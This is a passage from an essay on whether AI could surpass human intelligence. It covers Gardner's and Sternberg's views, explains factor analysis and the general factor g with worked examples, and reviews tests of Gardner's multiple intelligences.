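Gardner does want people to keep respect and ethics for themselves. At Harvard he said he didn't believe "for a minute" that these can or should be handed over to machines, and in February 2026 he wrote that our social, ethical and moral lives "cannot and should not" be. His reasons mostly support a claim about how people ought to live rather than about what machines are able to do, so these remarks give only limited support to the idea that he thinks machines will always fall short of us in some ways.

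Discussing respect in the *Five Minds* essay, Gardner argues that a person would hardly be alive without regular direct dealings with other people. If so, people can't hand those dealings to a machine, just as they can't have a machine exercise for them, however strong it is. He accepts that designers will build systems that treat people respectfully, and that many people already prefer the company of such systems.

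He admits that language models can offer ethical guidance "a good deal wiser" than most other sources. He still opposes letting them settle ethical dilemmas, because he thinks humans are the guardians of the planet and can't give up that role, even if machines become cleverer. He adds that if the planet is to be destroyed, humans should be the ones to do it.

Gardner's "cannot" may still include some doubt about machines' ability. In February 2026 he wrote of machines that "appear" or "claim" to be social and wise, which suggests that he isn't sure they would be. But ethics isn't one of his eight intelligences. In his interview for a Chinese journal, he says that he regards emotions and ethics as separate domains. So even if machines could never be ethical, they could still surpass people at all eight intelligences.

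In an essay on neuroscience in *Multiple Intelligences*, Gardner (2025) also suggests that if language models out-compute everyone, that kind of ability will matter less for human thriving, and people may come to value other intelligences more. But a change in what people value wouldn't make them better than machines at any of these abilities.

### Sternberg on what AI does to its users

Sternberg writes mainly about what AI does to the people who use it. In *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence* (2024), he argued that this damage had already begun. Preiss and Sternberg (2025), in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, repeat the 2024 paper's concerns that people lose skills they stop using, accept more mediocre work, and lose track of how much of a text is their own.

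Preiss and Sternberg draw some of their evidence from a field study by Bastani and colleagues, who gave high-school students one of two mathematics tutors built on the language model GPT-4. Performance rose by 48% with the first, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and by 127% with the second, which was designed to support learning. When the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the first did 17% worse than students who had never had a tutor. Safeguards in the second largely prevented this loss. The harm therefore depended on the tool's design, which fits Preiss and Sternberg's view that the effects of AI depend on how people adopt it.

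In *Does AI increase cognitive abilities, decrease them* (January 2026), Sternberg asks how AI will affect giftedness. It might reveal more gifted people, make others look gifted when they aren't, or cause gifted people to lose their abilities through disuse. He thinks the outcome depends on how each person uses AI. He also compares someone who submits an AI-written essay to the person in the Chinese Room, who produces good answers without understanding them. Such a user may eventually mistake the AI's abilities for their own.

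None of this implies a limit on machine intelligence. If Sternberg is right that people are getting worse at thinking, machines don't need to be as capable to overtake them.

### Whether Sternberg denies that machines could surpass us

Sternberg accepts that machines are ahead of people, or soon will be, on several abilities. He writes that AI is "well on the way" to leaving people, including gifted people, "in the dust" on IQ tests, and that its original products may be better than those of gifted humans. Preiss and Sternberg say that AI often works through complex problems orders of magnitude faster than people do, and that it is far better at finding patterns in massive datasets.

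However, in their abstract they describe analytical, creative and ethical reasoning as skills that "remain uniquely human". The article doesn't support this. They write that AI tools show some independent creativity, and ask which abilities people should preserve "even if machines can replicate or closely approximate them".

Its more specific claim is that AI is unlikely to displace *all* forms of human creativity. Preiss and Sternberg rely here on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who argued in 1998 that computers can generate ideas more easily than they can judge them. A program needs standards of value to judge an idea, and human standards are complicated, changeable and often unspoken. This was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write the standards down, but it is less of one for systems that learn from examples, which can pick up unspoken standards.

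Preiss and Sternberg add that problem finding, or noticing which questions are worth asking, is still a human attribute. Gardner disagrees, writing in *Education in the Second Quarter of the Twenty-First Century* that language models are at least as good as any living person at finding and solving problems.

In the January 2026 paper, Sternberg describes three things that people will still need to do for themselves, and he gives a different kind of reason for each:

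- **Thinking on the spot.** A person who gets an awkward question on a first date or in a job interview has no time to consult a chatbot. This is a limit on when people can use AI, and it doesn't show that the chatbot's answer would be worse.
- **Transformational creativity**, by which he means creativity that makes the world a better place. He says it must come from "the humans whose world it is". Like Gardner's remarks about guardianship, this is mostly about whose job it is.
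- **Wisdom and practical intelligence.** People need wisdom to decide what a better world would look like, and practical intelligence to bring it about. Sternberg says that IQ hasn't solved any of the world's great problems and that AI won't be able to either.

The last of these is the closest he comes to denying that machines could have superhuman ability, since a machine might do well or badly at working out how to bring about a better world. He argues that AI won't be enough because high IQs haven't been enough. That would follow only if AI had nothing to offer beyond what IQ tests measure, which he doesn't show. He doesn't argue from human abilities being separate either, and doing so would be awkward for him because in his theory the same mental components serve all of them.

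Preiss and Sternberg mention superintelligence as a goal that AI developers compete to reach. They criticise the developers' motives, including the desire for recognition and power, but don't call the goal impossible or meaningless. Sternberg ends his January paper by asking whether humans will exist in the future or AI-based robots will replace them, and answers that this is "up to us".

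## How test scores yield a general factor and broad abilities

On the tests psychologists have used most, a person's vocabulary score helps a fair amount in predicting how well that person mentally rotates shapes or continues a series of numbers. It would be almost no help if human abilities were separate, as the pluralist objection claims. Factor analysis summarizes these correlations as a general factor, and the simplest case requires only multiplication.

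### From a table of correlations to a factor

Spearman's model splits each test score into two parts. One part comes from g, which all the tests share. The other belongs to that test alone, and includes luck on the day as well as any special knack the test requires. With scores and g both stated in standard deviations above or below the average, the model is

$$z_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

$z_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, $e_i$ is the remainder, and $\lambda_i$ is the test's *factor loading*, which in this model is the correlation between the test and g. The remainders don't correlate with g or with each other. So a vocabulary test and a mental rotation test correlate only because both correlate with the same hidden variable, g (Kovacs, 2016).

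The model predicts the correlation between any two tests. A correlation is the average product of two sets of standardised scores. Multiply $\lambda_1 g + e_1$ by $\lambda_2 g + e_2$, and every term with a remainder in it averages zero, while $g^2$ averages 1 because g has a standard deviation of 1. That leaves

$$r_{12} = \lambda_1 \lambda_2$$

Suppose that vocabulary loads 0.8 on g, number series 0.7, mental rotation 0.6 and memory for digits 0.5. Vocabulary and number series should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the other five correlations follow in the same way:

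| | Vocabulary | Number series | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | 0.56 | | |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A researcher has to work backwards, because the correlations are all there is to start from. To find the loading of vocabulary, multiply its correlations with two other tests and divide by the correlation between those two:

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42} = 0.64$$

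The square root is 0.8, as it should be. Real correlations contain sampling error, so a computer program searches for the loadings that most closely reproduce the whole table.

The model could turn out to be wrong, since it has to explain six correlations with only four loadings. Spearman later devised a check for this. Pair off the four tests in each of the three possible ways and multiply the two correlations:

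- 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each is all four loadings multiplied together. If a second verbal test that also loads 0.7 on g replaces number series, the two verbal tests might correlate at 0.70 instead of 0.56, because both draw on knowledge of words. The first product would then rise to 0.21 while the other two stayed at 0.168, and one factor would no longer explain the table. The extra correlation reflects something the verbal tests share and the others lack, which is how a broad ability shows up in the data.

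Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores (the square of their standard deviation) that g accounts for. In the original example the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, which average 43.5%. This average is realistic, as the intelligence researcher Ian Deary wrote in The Psychologist that g accounts for about 40–50% of the variance when a large sample of people takes a varied set of mental tests.

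Any table of solidly positive correlations will yield some general factor, so the discovery is that scores on different tests correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, which g summarizes. Factor analysis also doesn't establish what causes the correlations. *A gaggle of g's* recounts how the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that overlapping group factors could produce much the same pattern without any g.

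### Spearman's pupils

Spearman published the first table of this kind in 1904 in *General Intelligence*, which compared children's school performance with their results on simple tests of the senses, such as telling apart two nearly identical tones. At one preparatory school, he had results for classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music. For the four academic subjects, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close to the equal values a single factor implies.

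Music matters most here because Gardner counts it as a separate intelligence. In Spearman's table, it correlated at 0.63 with classics and 0.51 with mathematics, both higher than its correlation with pitch discrimination. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated that musical talent correlated at 0.70 with general intelligence, which would leave about half of the variance in musical talent specific to music. He also mentioned that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually, which is consistent with a correlation of this size.

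Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that everything else involved in each activity is specific to it. His evidence was thin, since the main correlation in his series on pitch came from only 22 pupils. He admitted that his law needed "a much vaster corroborative basis".

The second half of his conclusion turned out to be wrong, and his own data contained some evidence against it. He compared two kinds of Latin exercise with two kinds of French exercise. What the Latin exercises had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what the French ones had in common, so each language involved some ability or training that the other didn't. Later researchers found many such clusters of related tests.

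### Thurstone's primary abilities

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, started from the clusters. He gave 56 tests to college students and sorted the tests into several "primary abilities", with no general factor. This seemed to refute Spearman until psychologists realised that Thurstone's method had hidden g. Jensen (1984) calls g's disappearance a mathematical artefact.

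Many different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations equally well, just as a surveyor can map a field with axes pointing in any direction. Thurstone looked for factors that would make each test load on as few of them as possible. If the analyst also requires the factors to be uncorrelated, whatever all the tests share is divided among the factors, and none of them looks general. If the analyst lets the factors correlate, the analyst can apply the same procedure to the correlations between them. The general factor then reappears one level up, as what Thurstone called a second-order factor.

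Thurstone and Thurstone (1941), in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, did this with sixty tests taken by eighth-grade schoolchildren. They found six abilities that they could interpret with some confidence:

| Ability | Typical task | Loading on the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Pick the synonym of a difficult word | 0.72 |
| Induction | Find the rule behind a series of letters | 0.63 |
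| Word fluency | Quickly write words with a given first letter | 0.62 |
| Space | Recognise a figure after rotation | 0.50 |
| Number | Add and multiply | 0.40 |
| Rote memory | Memorise pairs of words and numbers | 0.14 |

The Thurstones wrote that their findings "seem to support Spearman's claim for a general intellective factor", but the support was only partial. The general factor accounts for 29% of the variance in the six abilities (the average of the squared loadings), and rote memory is almost independent of it. The Thurstones had designed their tests to isolate one ability at a time, and they reported that most of the primary abilities correlate only weakly in adults. These results are much more favorable to pluralism than Spearman's table, although all fifteen correlations between the six abilities are positive.

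The six abilities also don't match Gardner's intelligences well. Two of the tests asked for synonyms, so both would seem to belong to his linguistic intelligence. In one, children picked a word's synonym from a printed list, and this test loaded 0.68 on verbal comprehension and almost zero on word fluency. In the other, they had to think up three synonyms for an easy word, and this test loaded 0.51 on word fluency and almost zero on verbal comprehension. Induction and rote memory each appeared in tests made of words, shapes and numbers, which are kinds of content that Gardner assigns to different intelligences.

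Although the Thurstones accepted a general factor, they wanted schools to give each child a profile of six scores rather than just an IQ, because two children with the same overall result "can be entirely different persons". They didn't object to averaging the scores as long as nobody mistook the average for a measurement of one basic function.

Thurstone (1944), in *Second-Order Factors*, used a collection of rectangular boxes to explain how a general factor and separate abilities could both exist. Suppose someone takes measurements such as the diagonal of each box's front and the area of its top, then runs a factor analysis on them. The three resulting factors are length, width and height. These correlate, because a box six feet long is seldom two inches wide, and their correlations yield a second-order factor that we would call size. Some boxes are indeed bigger than others, but size isn't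 a fourth dimension alongside the other three, and two boxes of the same size can have very different shapes.

Thurstone warned that a second-order factor can be an accident of which boxes or people are in the sample. For example, a set of figures whose dimensions vary at random yields no size factor. He thought researchers would need to look for a deeper cause only if the same pattern kept appearing in groups selected in different ways.

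### Cattell, Horn and Carroll

Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, divided general ability in two. *Fluid* ability is skill at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized* ability is the knowledge and skill people gain from schooling and experience. The two are correlated, but fluid ability tends to peak at around twenty and then decline, while crystallized ability holds steady or grows through adulthood. Cattell's student John Horn added further broad abilities, including visual-spatial reasoning and speed.

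Horn knew that the broad abilities correlate, but he rejected g as a real ability because he thought the general factor was a different mixture in each set of tests. A psychologist can therefore reject g without accepting Gardner's view that being good at one thing predicts little about being good at another.

In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets from earlier research and arrived at a hierarchical model with g at the top. Deary notes that the general factor appeared even in the data of Thurstone and of J. P. Guilford, whose theory divided intelligence into well over a hundred independent abilities.

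Psychologists later combined the two schemes as the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which now underlies most major intelligence tests and which some researchers use to score AI systems. Its broad abilities are wide categories that contain narrower skills. One is short-term memory, which a summary from Sacramento State defines as holding information in awareness and using it within seconds. It includes memory span, which is recalling items in order after one presentation, and working memory, which is doing something with the items as well. The model's namesakes disagreed about whether there is a general ability; Carroll considered the evidence for one overwhelming, according to the encyclopedia article *Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory*.

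The list of broad abilities is less well established than g. In *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, Major (2010) points out that the model has ten broad abilities and that a proper test of it needs at least three subtests for each. Hardly any study has thirty suitable subtests, and a typical one covers four or five of the abilities. Major also cites an analysis which found that commercial intelligence tests measured fewer distinct factors than their developers claimed. He prefers a different model, with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities below g. Since experts disagree about the broad abilities, Gardner's count of eight is hardly enough to show that he is wrong.

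### What one test measures

A hierarchical model makes it possible to say how much of a single test result is general. Suppose that a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on verbal ability, and that verbal ability loads 0.7 on g. The test's loading on g is the product, 0.56, and its variance divides up as follows:

- **g:** 0.56² = 0.31, or 31%.
- **Verbal ability apart from g:** 0.8² × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.33, or 33%.
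- **The test's own remainder:** 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or 36%.

A second verbal test with the same loadings would correlate with this one at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A spatial test with the same loadings on its own broad ability and on g would correlate with the first verbal test at 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.31. The first correlation is higher, as Gardner's seventh sign requires, but the second is still well above zero.

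Some researchers use a *bifactor model* instead. In a hierarchical model, g affects a test only by way of a broad ability. In a bifactor model, g and the broad ability each affect the test directly, and the broad ability is by definition whatever the verbal tests share once g is out of the picture. The vocabulary test in the example would have this equation, with all the factors uncorrelated:

$$z = 0.56\,g + 0.57\,v + 0.60\,e$$

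So far this only restates the hierarchical result, but the two models differ when there are several verbal tests. In the hierarchical model, all of these tests depend on g and verbal ability in the same ratio, here 49 to 51. In the bifactor model the ratio can vary, so interpreting proverbs could depend mostly on g and spelling mostly on verbal ability. Thurstone described both arrangements in 1944 and expected the second-order general factor to be more fundamental, because it helps to make up the other abilities instead of being separate from them.

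The choice between a hierarchical and a bifactor model affects how to read a profile of test scores. A high verbal score in a hierarchical model may be largely due to high g, whereas a high score on the verbal factor in a bifactor model means that someone is better with words than their general level would suggest.

### Whether g changes with the tests

If Horn is right that g is only an average of whatever tests a researcher picks, different sets of tests should produce different g's.

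Researchers had already shown that different methods of extracting g from the same tests give nearly identical results, with correlations from 0.93 to 0.999. Such high correlations are mathematically expected, because two weighted sums of many positively correlated scores will correlate highly when all the weights are positive. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) made a more demanding comparison, between g factors extracted from different sets of tests. It used data from 436 adults aged 18 to 79, most of them twins who had grown up apart or relatives and spouses of those twins. During a week of assessments, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries, or sets of tests, that had no tasks in common and were developed by different psychologists with different ideas of intelligence. One emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised patterns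 and reasoning without words, and the third was the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test.

Johnson and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to each of the three batteries and found that the general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The model removes the error in individual tests from these factors, so people's actual IQ scores on the three batteries would agree less closely. But the correlations are very hard to reconcile with the idea that g is a different mixture in each battery.

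The same data are evidence against a single undivided intelligence. When Johnson and colleagues removed the broad abilities from their model and kept only g, it fitted significantly worse. Its error rose from 0.069 to 0.104 on a standard index where 0.05 or less counts as a close fit. They estimated that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. The other half wasn't just noise, because parts of it correlated from one battery to another and tests could measure it about as reliably as they measured g.

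Major describes the limits of this stability. Batteries with eleven or more tests have produced nearly identical general factors, but in a later study by some of the same researchers, the g from one battery correlated as low as 0.77 with the g from others. That battery consisted of four similar puzzles with no verbal content. In his own analysis, Major drew random batteries of two, four or eight tests from the twin study and checked how much the loadings of eight further tests depended on which other tests were in the battery. He concluded that general factors from batteries this small aren't accurate enough for theoretical research unless the analyst uses a hierarchical model.

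He is especially critical of principal components analysis, a popular shortcut that overstates g because it doesn't separate what tests share from what is specific to each. In the four invented tests above, the first component would account for 57% of the variance, although g accounts for only 43.5%.

It is also unclear which abilities are closest to g. Many psychologists regard Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes, as the purest measure of g. But in the study by Johnson and colleagues, a somewhat modified version of Raven's had a g loading of 0.67, while the three vocabulary tests had loadings of 0.81 or 0.82. *More than just 1 g* cites the conflicting evidence on this point as a reason to distinguish two general factors, one built up from acquired abilities and a higher-level one that influences reasoning.

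A pluralist's better reply to *Just one g* is that all three batteries leave out most of what Gardner cares about. The researchers skipped some tests to save time and avoid duplication, including tests of auditory ability, drawing, aiming, originality and social perception. They also dropped a test of aesthetic judgment from the analysis because they didn't consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability. These are some of the tests closest to Gardner's musical, bodily and interpersonal intelligences. The study shows that g is stable across different selections of tasks involving words, numbers, shapes and memory, but only tests of abilities like dancing or consoling a friend could show whether g extends to them.

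### Whether g changes with the culture

Gardner defines an intelligence partly by what a culture values, so one can reasonably ask whether g is a product of Western schooling. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham searched for existing test data from non-Western, nonindustrialised countries and published the results in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019). Warne said in a statement from Utah Valley University that they looked for places where g would be least likely to appear if it were specific to Western samples.

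Warne and Burningham found 97 samples with a total of 52,340 people and analysed each sample separately. In 71 of them a single factor emerged unambiguously. The other 26 produced several factors, so Warne and Burningham factored the correlations between those factors, as Thurstone had done, and got a single general factor at the second level in 23 cases, bringing the total to 94 of the 97 samples. Of the remaining three, two didn't allow a second-level analysis, and one gave more than one second-level factor under only one of the two methods they used. On average the first factor explained 45.9% of the variance, about the same as in Western samples.

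Some of the 71 samples may have yielded one factor because the original researchers used too few tests to reveal broad abilities, so this result shouldn't count against broad abilities. It also doesn't make average scores comparable between countries, because tests can correlate positively in two places even if a question is much harder in one of them for reasons unrelated to ability. The result does meet Thurstone's condition that a general factor should recur in groups selected in different ways. Fradera, in an article for the British Psychological Society, reports that Warne and Burningham were "astonished at the uniformity of these results" but still doubted whether people worldwide would ever agree on what "intelligence" means.

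### A general factor and real profiles

The main scientific rival to the pluralist theory is therefore a model with both g and distinct abilities, such as Carroll's hierarchy. Kelly tries to refute the idea of a single linear scale, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel, but refuting that idea would not refute Carroll's hierarchy. Psychologists who accept the hierarchy already expect a person to be stronger in some abilities than in others.

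Two broad abilities that each load 0.7 on g correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. On the IQ scale, the gap between a person's scores on the two abilities then has a standard deviation of about 15 points. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about a third of people are more than 15 points better at one ability than at the other. The standard deviation of the gap would be 21 points if the abilities were completely separate, and there would be no gap if intelligence were a single undivided ability. The general factor therefore makes people's ability profiles flatter, but still far from flat. It also helps predict one ability from the other, since about two-thirds of people who are above average on one are above average on the other, compared with half if the abilities were separate.

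So even a strikingly uneven profile is no evidence for Gardner over Carroll. For the abilities these batteries cover, the first step of the pluralist objection holds only in a weak form, in which people have real strengths and weaknesses around a general level. Someone who accepts only this weak form can still say that a single number leaves out about half of what the tests measure, but they can no longer use the human data to show that an overall comparison between two people is meaningless.

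## How Gardner's intelligences fared when they were tested

*Beyond g* tested all eight of Gardner's intelligences together, unlike ordinary test batteries. It began as Visser's thesis and became a 2006 journal article with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon. It is still the most direct test of whether the intelligences are independent.

### Two tests for each intelligence

Visser gave 200 people two tests of each intelligence and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. For most of the intelligences, Visser included tests that don't use words, so that people good with language wouldn't have an advantage on all of them.

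All the tests of what Visser calls purely cognitive abilities correlated with the measure of general ability. The sixteen tests showed a positive manifold, a pattern of positive correlations among tests, and yielded a large general factor. A mathematical reasoning test and a classification task from the naturalist domain had the two highest loadings on that factor. The naturalist result is awkward for Gardner, who added naturalist intelligence to his list as a separate ability. He could say that classifying beetles takes logic, as classifying numbers does, but then it isn't clear how much of naturalist intelligence is separate from logical ability.

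The musical and bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability. This is the best evidence from test scores for Gardner's theory. But with 200 people, a correlation below about 0.14 isn't statistically significant, so there could still be a weak relationship. Unreliable tests also correlate less with everything else. Even so, this result would be surprising if musical talent and general intelligence had a correlation of 0.70, as Spearman estimated.

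The evidence is against Gardner on language, logic, space and the classification of natural things, but he may well be right about music and movement. Few of his opponents would mind conceding those two. The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham points out in *Reframing the Mind* that Cattell and Thurstone also discussed abilities such as music and athletics, but called them talents or abilities rather than intelligences. A critic who makes the pluralist objection can therefore still say that dancing has little to do with reasoning, but not that verbal, mathematical and spatial ability are unrelated.

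### What would count as a fair test

In 2006, Gardner replied to Visser, Ashton and Vernon that the tests correlated only because they all relied on linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. Visser and colleagues answered that a correlation depends on whether people who score higher on one task also tend to score higher on another, not on whether the tasks use language or reasoning. Waterhouse (2023) summarises the exchange in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*.

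Suppose all the runners in a race have to read a sign to find the starting line. The race now requires reading, but if every runner can read the sign, reading doesn't affect who wins, and the sign won't make running speed correlate with vocabulary. This answer is weaker if some people struggle with the test instructions. They would do badly on every test, and the tests would correlate for a reason that has nothing to do with music or plants. Visser's nonverbal tests reduce this problem for language.

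Gardner's point about logic is more of a problem for his own theory. If skill at reasoning helps people with shapes, plants and other people's motives, then one ability contributes to several of his intelligences, which is very close to what his opponents say.

In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) call for "intelligence-fair" tests, which assess each intelligence in its natural setting. A tester would judge bodily-kinesthetic intelligence by having people move, and interpersonal intelligence by watching them deal with others. Gardner and Moran accept that researchers could build tests of every intelligence and examine the correlations between them. They also explain in advance why the correlations might be positive. Some people, they say, have a "searchlight" profile, with intelligences of comparable strength, while others have a "laserlike" profile,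 with one or two that stand out.

This explanation mostly redescribes the finding. If many people have level profiles, some high and others low, the intelligences will correlate across the population. A psychologist who accepts g would say that these people differ in general ability.

Visser and colleagues asked Gardner to supply measures, but he has decided to stay out of testing, partly because it is expensive and partly because he fears that schools would label children "music smart" or "interpersonally stupid". Others have tried to measure the intelligences, without much success. About a thousand schools used one questionnaire, the Teele Inventory of Multiple Intelligences, until researchers found that its scales didn't measure anything consistently. Self-ratings are no substitute for tests, because those of Visser's participants matched their performance in only some of the intelligences.

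### Children at play with Gardner's own tasks

Gardner helped to design one set of tasks. In the 1980s he and his colleagues created Project Spectrum, a preschool classroom stocked like a children's museum, where adults could watch what each child did. Rousseau (2021), in *"Neuromyths" and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory*, describes its fifteen activities as covering seven areas of knowledge. To show interpersonal intelligence, for example, children moved figures around a scale model of their classroom. Gardner and Moran report that children as young as three or four had distinctive profiles on these tasks. Carroll's model also allows for uneven profiles, so the important question is whether the scores correlate.

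Psychologists led by Leandro Almeida gave Spectrum tasks to 294 Spanish children aged five to seven. The tasks covered six intelligences and left out the two personal ones. Children made up a story about characters in a model scene, sang songs, modelled figures in clay, and played a dinosaur board game with one die for the number of squares and another for the direction. Trained observers rated them from 1 to 4 on a checklist of skills. The children didn't have to fill in a form, so Gardner's usual complaint about tests doesn't apply.

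All fifteen correlations between the six intelligences were positive but low, averaging about 0.23. The highest was 0.35, between the naturalist and bodily-kinesthetic tasks. Music was the most independent, with an average correlation of 0.15 with the other five. The true relationships might be stronger, because the observers' ratings for music and movement weren't very consistent, which lowers correlations. They might also be weaker, because the sample mixed three school years and older children do better at most things, which raises correlations unless the analysis adjusts for age. Observers who were impressed by a child's work on one task may also have rated that child generously on others, which would raise the correlations too.

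The children also took a conventional battery of aptitude tests. Waterhouse reports that Almeida and colleagues looked for a single general factor across both kinds of assessment but found two, one for the conventional tests and one for Gardner's tasks. Gardner could fairly say that his tasks measure something ordinary tests miss. However, his theory implies that they measure six different things, and a single factor was enough to describe the scores on all six.

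Other studies with measures of Gardner's intelligences have produced more factors:

- In 1996, Jonathan Plucker and colleagues reported separate linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial factors in an assessment for finding gifted children from poor and minority families. But their method required uncorrelated factors, which hides any general factor, as in Thurstone's early work. When Michael Pyryt later allowed the factors to correlate, a general factor appeared.
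- Juan Luis Castejón and colleagues (2010) compared several models of scores on Spectrum activities. Waterhouse reports that none fitted entirely well, and that the best one had intelligences that correlated but were still partly distinct.
- An analysis that split the 294 Spanish children into stronger and weaker performers found three factors among the stronger children and two among the weaker. Unfortunately, sorting children by their scores on the tasks removes much of the variation that a general factor would summarise, so one would expect a weaker general factor in each group even if it were strong in the whole sample.

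None of these results supports six or eight independent intelligences, or a general factor as strong as the one in ordinary test batteries. Average correlations of 0.23 are low enough that abilities could develop at quite different rates, at least in small children.

### What brain damage can show

Gardner gives more weight to evidence from patients with brain damage than to any of these correlations. Willingham uses an example to show why an injury that destroys one ability and spares another doesn't prove that the two are separate.

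Suppose mathematical reasoning depends on mental processes A, B, C, D and E, spatial reasoning depends on B, C, D, E and F, and each process has its own area of the brain. An injury to the area for A would impair a patient's mathematical reasoning but not their spatial reasoning, and an injury to the area for F would do the reverse. The two abilities would meet Gardner's criterion for separate intelligences, even though they share four of their five processes.

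It is easy to work out how strongly these abilities would correlate in healthy people. Assume that people vary equally and independently in all six processes, and that a person's score on each ability is the sum of its five processes. Then the correlation is the number of shared processes divided by the number in each ability:

$$r = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

If the abilities shared only process B, the correlation would be 0.2, and if they shared no processes, it would be zero. In all three cases, damage to A alone would harm mathematics and spare spatial reasoning, so we can't tell from the patient's symptoms how strong the correlation is. Real abilities that share no processes might still correlate, for instance because good schooling or good health improves both.

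Savants raise a similar problem. Under the hierarchical model, two abilities that correlate at 0.49 will differ by 45 IQ points or more in about three people in a thousand. In a large city that is thousands of people, some of whom score 130 on one ability and 85 on the other. Many savants are more uneven than this, but like the patients, they don't show how abilities go together in most people. The growing evidence of abilities impaired or spared in isolation, which Gardner now connects with neurodiversity, doesn't show this either.

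Willingham thinks Gardner's other criteria are also too easy to satisfy, and proposes some intelligences of his own to show it. Brain damage can isolate either humour or memory, and each has its own course of development and would have been useful to our ancestors. He is also prepared to defend intelligences for smell and spelling, and to split spatial intelligence into near and far space, which brings the total to thirteen. He thinks test scores are the best evidence of whether intelligences are independent, and that Gardner has routinely ignored them.

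### The search for eight networks in the brain

Gardner has also made claims about how healthy brains work. Waterhouse (2006), in *Multiple Intelligences, the Mozart Effect, and Emotional Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the theory "demands" different neural mechanisms for language than for spatial or interpersonal processing. Gardner also said that if the cortex represented music and space identically, that would suggest a single intelligence instead of two. Neuroscientists could check such claims by scanning people while they do tasks that draw on each intelligence.

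In 2006 Waterhouse found no published study that had validated the intelligences, and in 2023 she wrote that nobody had yet looked directly for their basis in the brain. She searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for "validity Gardner multiple intelligences" and found only two papers, neither of which tested the theory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search for Gardner's name will miss most of the relevant work. A neuroscientist who compares language with logic has no reason to mention him.

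Waterhouse has a stronger argument, based on later neuroscience. When Gardner wrote *Frames of Mind*, many neuroscientists thought that the brain had modules, each dedicated to one kind of content. An analysis of more than 2,000 imaging studies has since found that every brain region takes part in a variety of tasks, and that language, vision, emotion and mathematics don't have separate regions. One likely reason is that evolution reuses old circuits for new skills. These findings make it hard to believe in Gardner's set of separate computers.

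She goes too far, though, when she says that language shares its networks with mathematics, music and logic so much that no dedicated language network can be isolated. That view doesn't easily explain the two patients with severe aphasia who could still solve logical puzzles. Two abilities can share many regions even if each also depends on some that the other doesn't need, as in Willingham's example.

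Branton Shearer, a psychologist who sells an assessment of the multiple intelligences, thinks the same kind of research supports Gardner. In *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* (Shearer, 2018), he describes matching more than 500 studies of brain function to the skills that make up each intelligence, and concludes that all eight have "unique neural architectures". He admits that this is his personal view and that most experts probably don't share it.

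Shearer's own summary of the results shows a lot of overlap. The frontal and temporal lobes are each among the main regions for seven of the eight intelligences. Linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence have the same main regions (frontal, temporal and parietal) and differ only in the smaller areas within them. Waterhouse points out that one of Shearer's earlier papers assigned language to eight regions that make up nearly the entire brain. She also complains that the paper didn't properly explain how he and his co-author chose their studies.

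Another problem with Shearer's method is that he began with Gardner's eight categories and sorted existing experiments into them. Sorting experiments on chess, cooking and gardening in the same way would also show somewhat different brain activity for each, because the tasks are different, but it wouldn't show that a person's skill at chess was unrelated to their skill at cooking. Shearer thinks that general intelligence and multiple intelligences are compatible, so even if he is right about the brain, that isn't enough to support the pluralist objection.

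The dispute over the brain has become mixed up with one over teaching. Several researchers call the theory a *neuromyth*, a popular but unscientific belief about the brain. Gardner objects that the theory is psychological and was never neurological, but Waterhouse and Rousseau both quote him saying otherwise. Rousseau still considers the theory plausible and legitimate science. He says the myth is the belief that children learn better when teachers match lessons to each child's profile of intelligences, and that nobody can test this properly without good measures of those profiles. In one survey of 972 teachers in Quebec, 68% agreed that teachers must take a pupil's predominant intelligence profile into account.

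Even if lessons based on Gardner's theory worked, that wouldn't show that the intelligences are separate, because other things about the lessons could help. Teachers who try something new tend to be enthusiastic, pupils pay attention to novelty, and going over a topic in several ways involves a lot of repetition. Willingham mentions a study of 41 schools that used Gardner's ideas, in which test scores rose at 78% of them. The study had no comparison schools, so we can't tell how much of the rise, if any, was due to those ideas.

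### Gardner's defence in 2026

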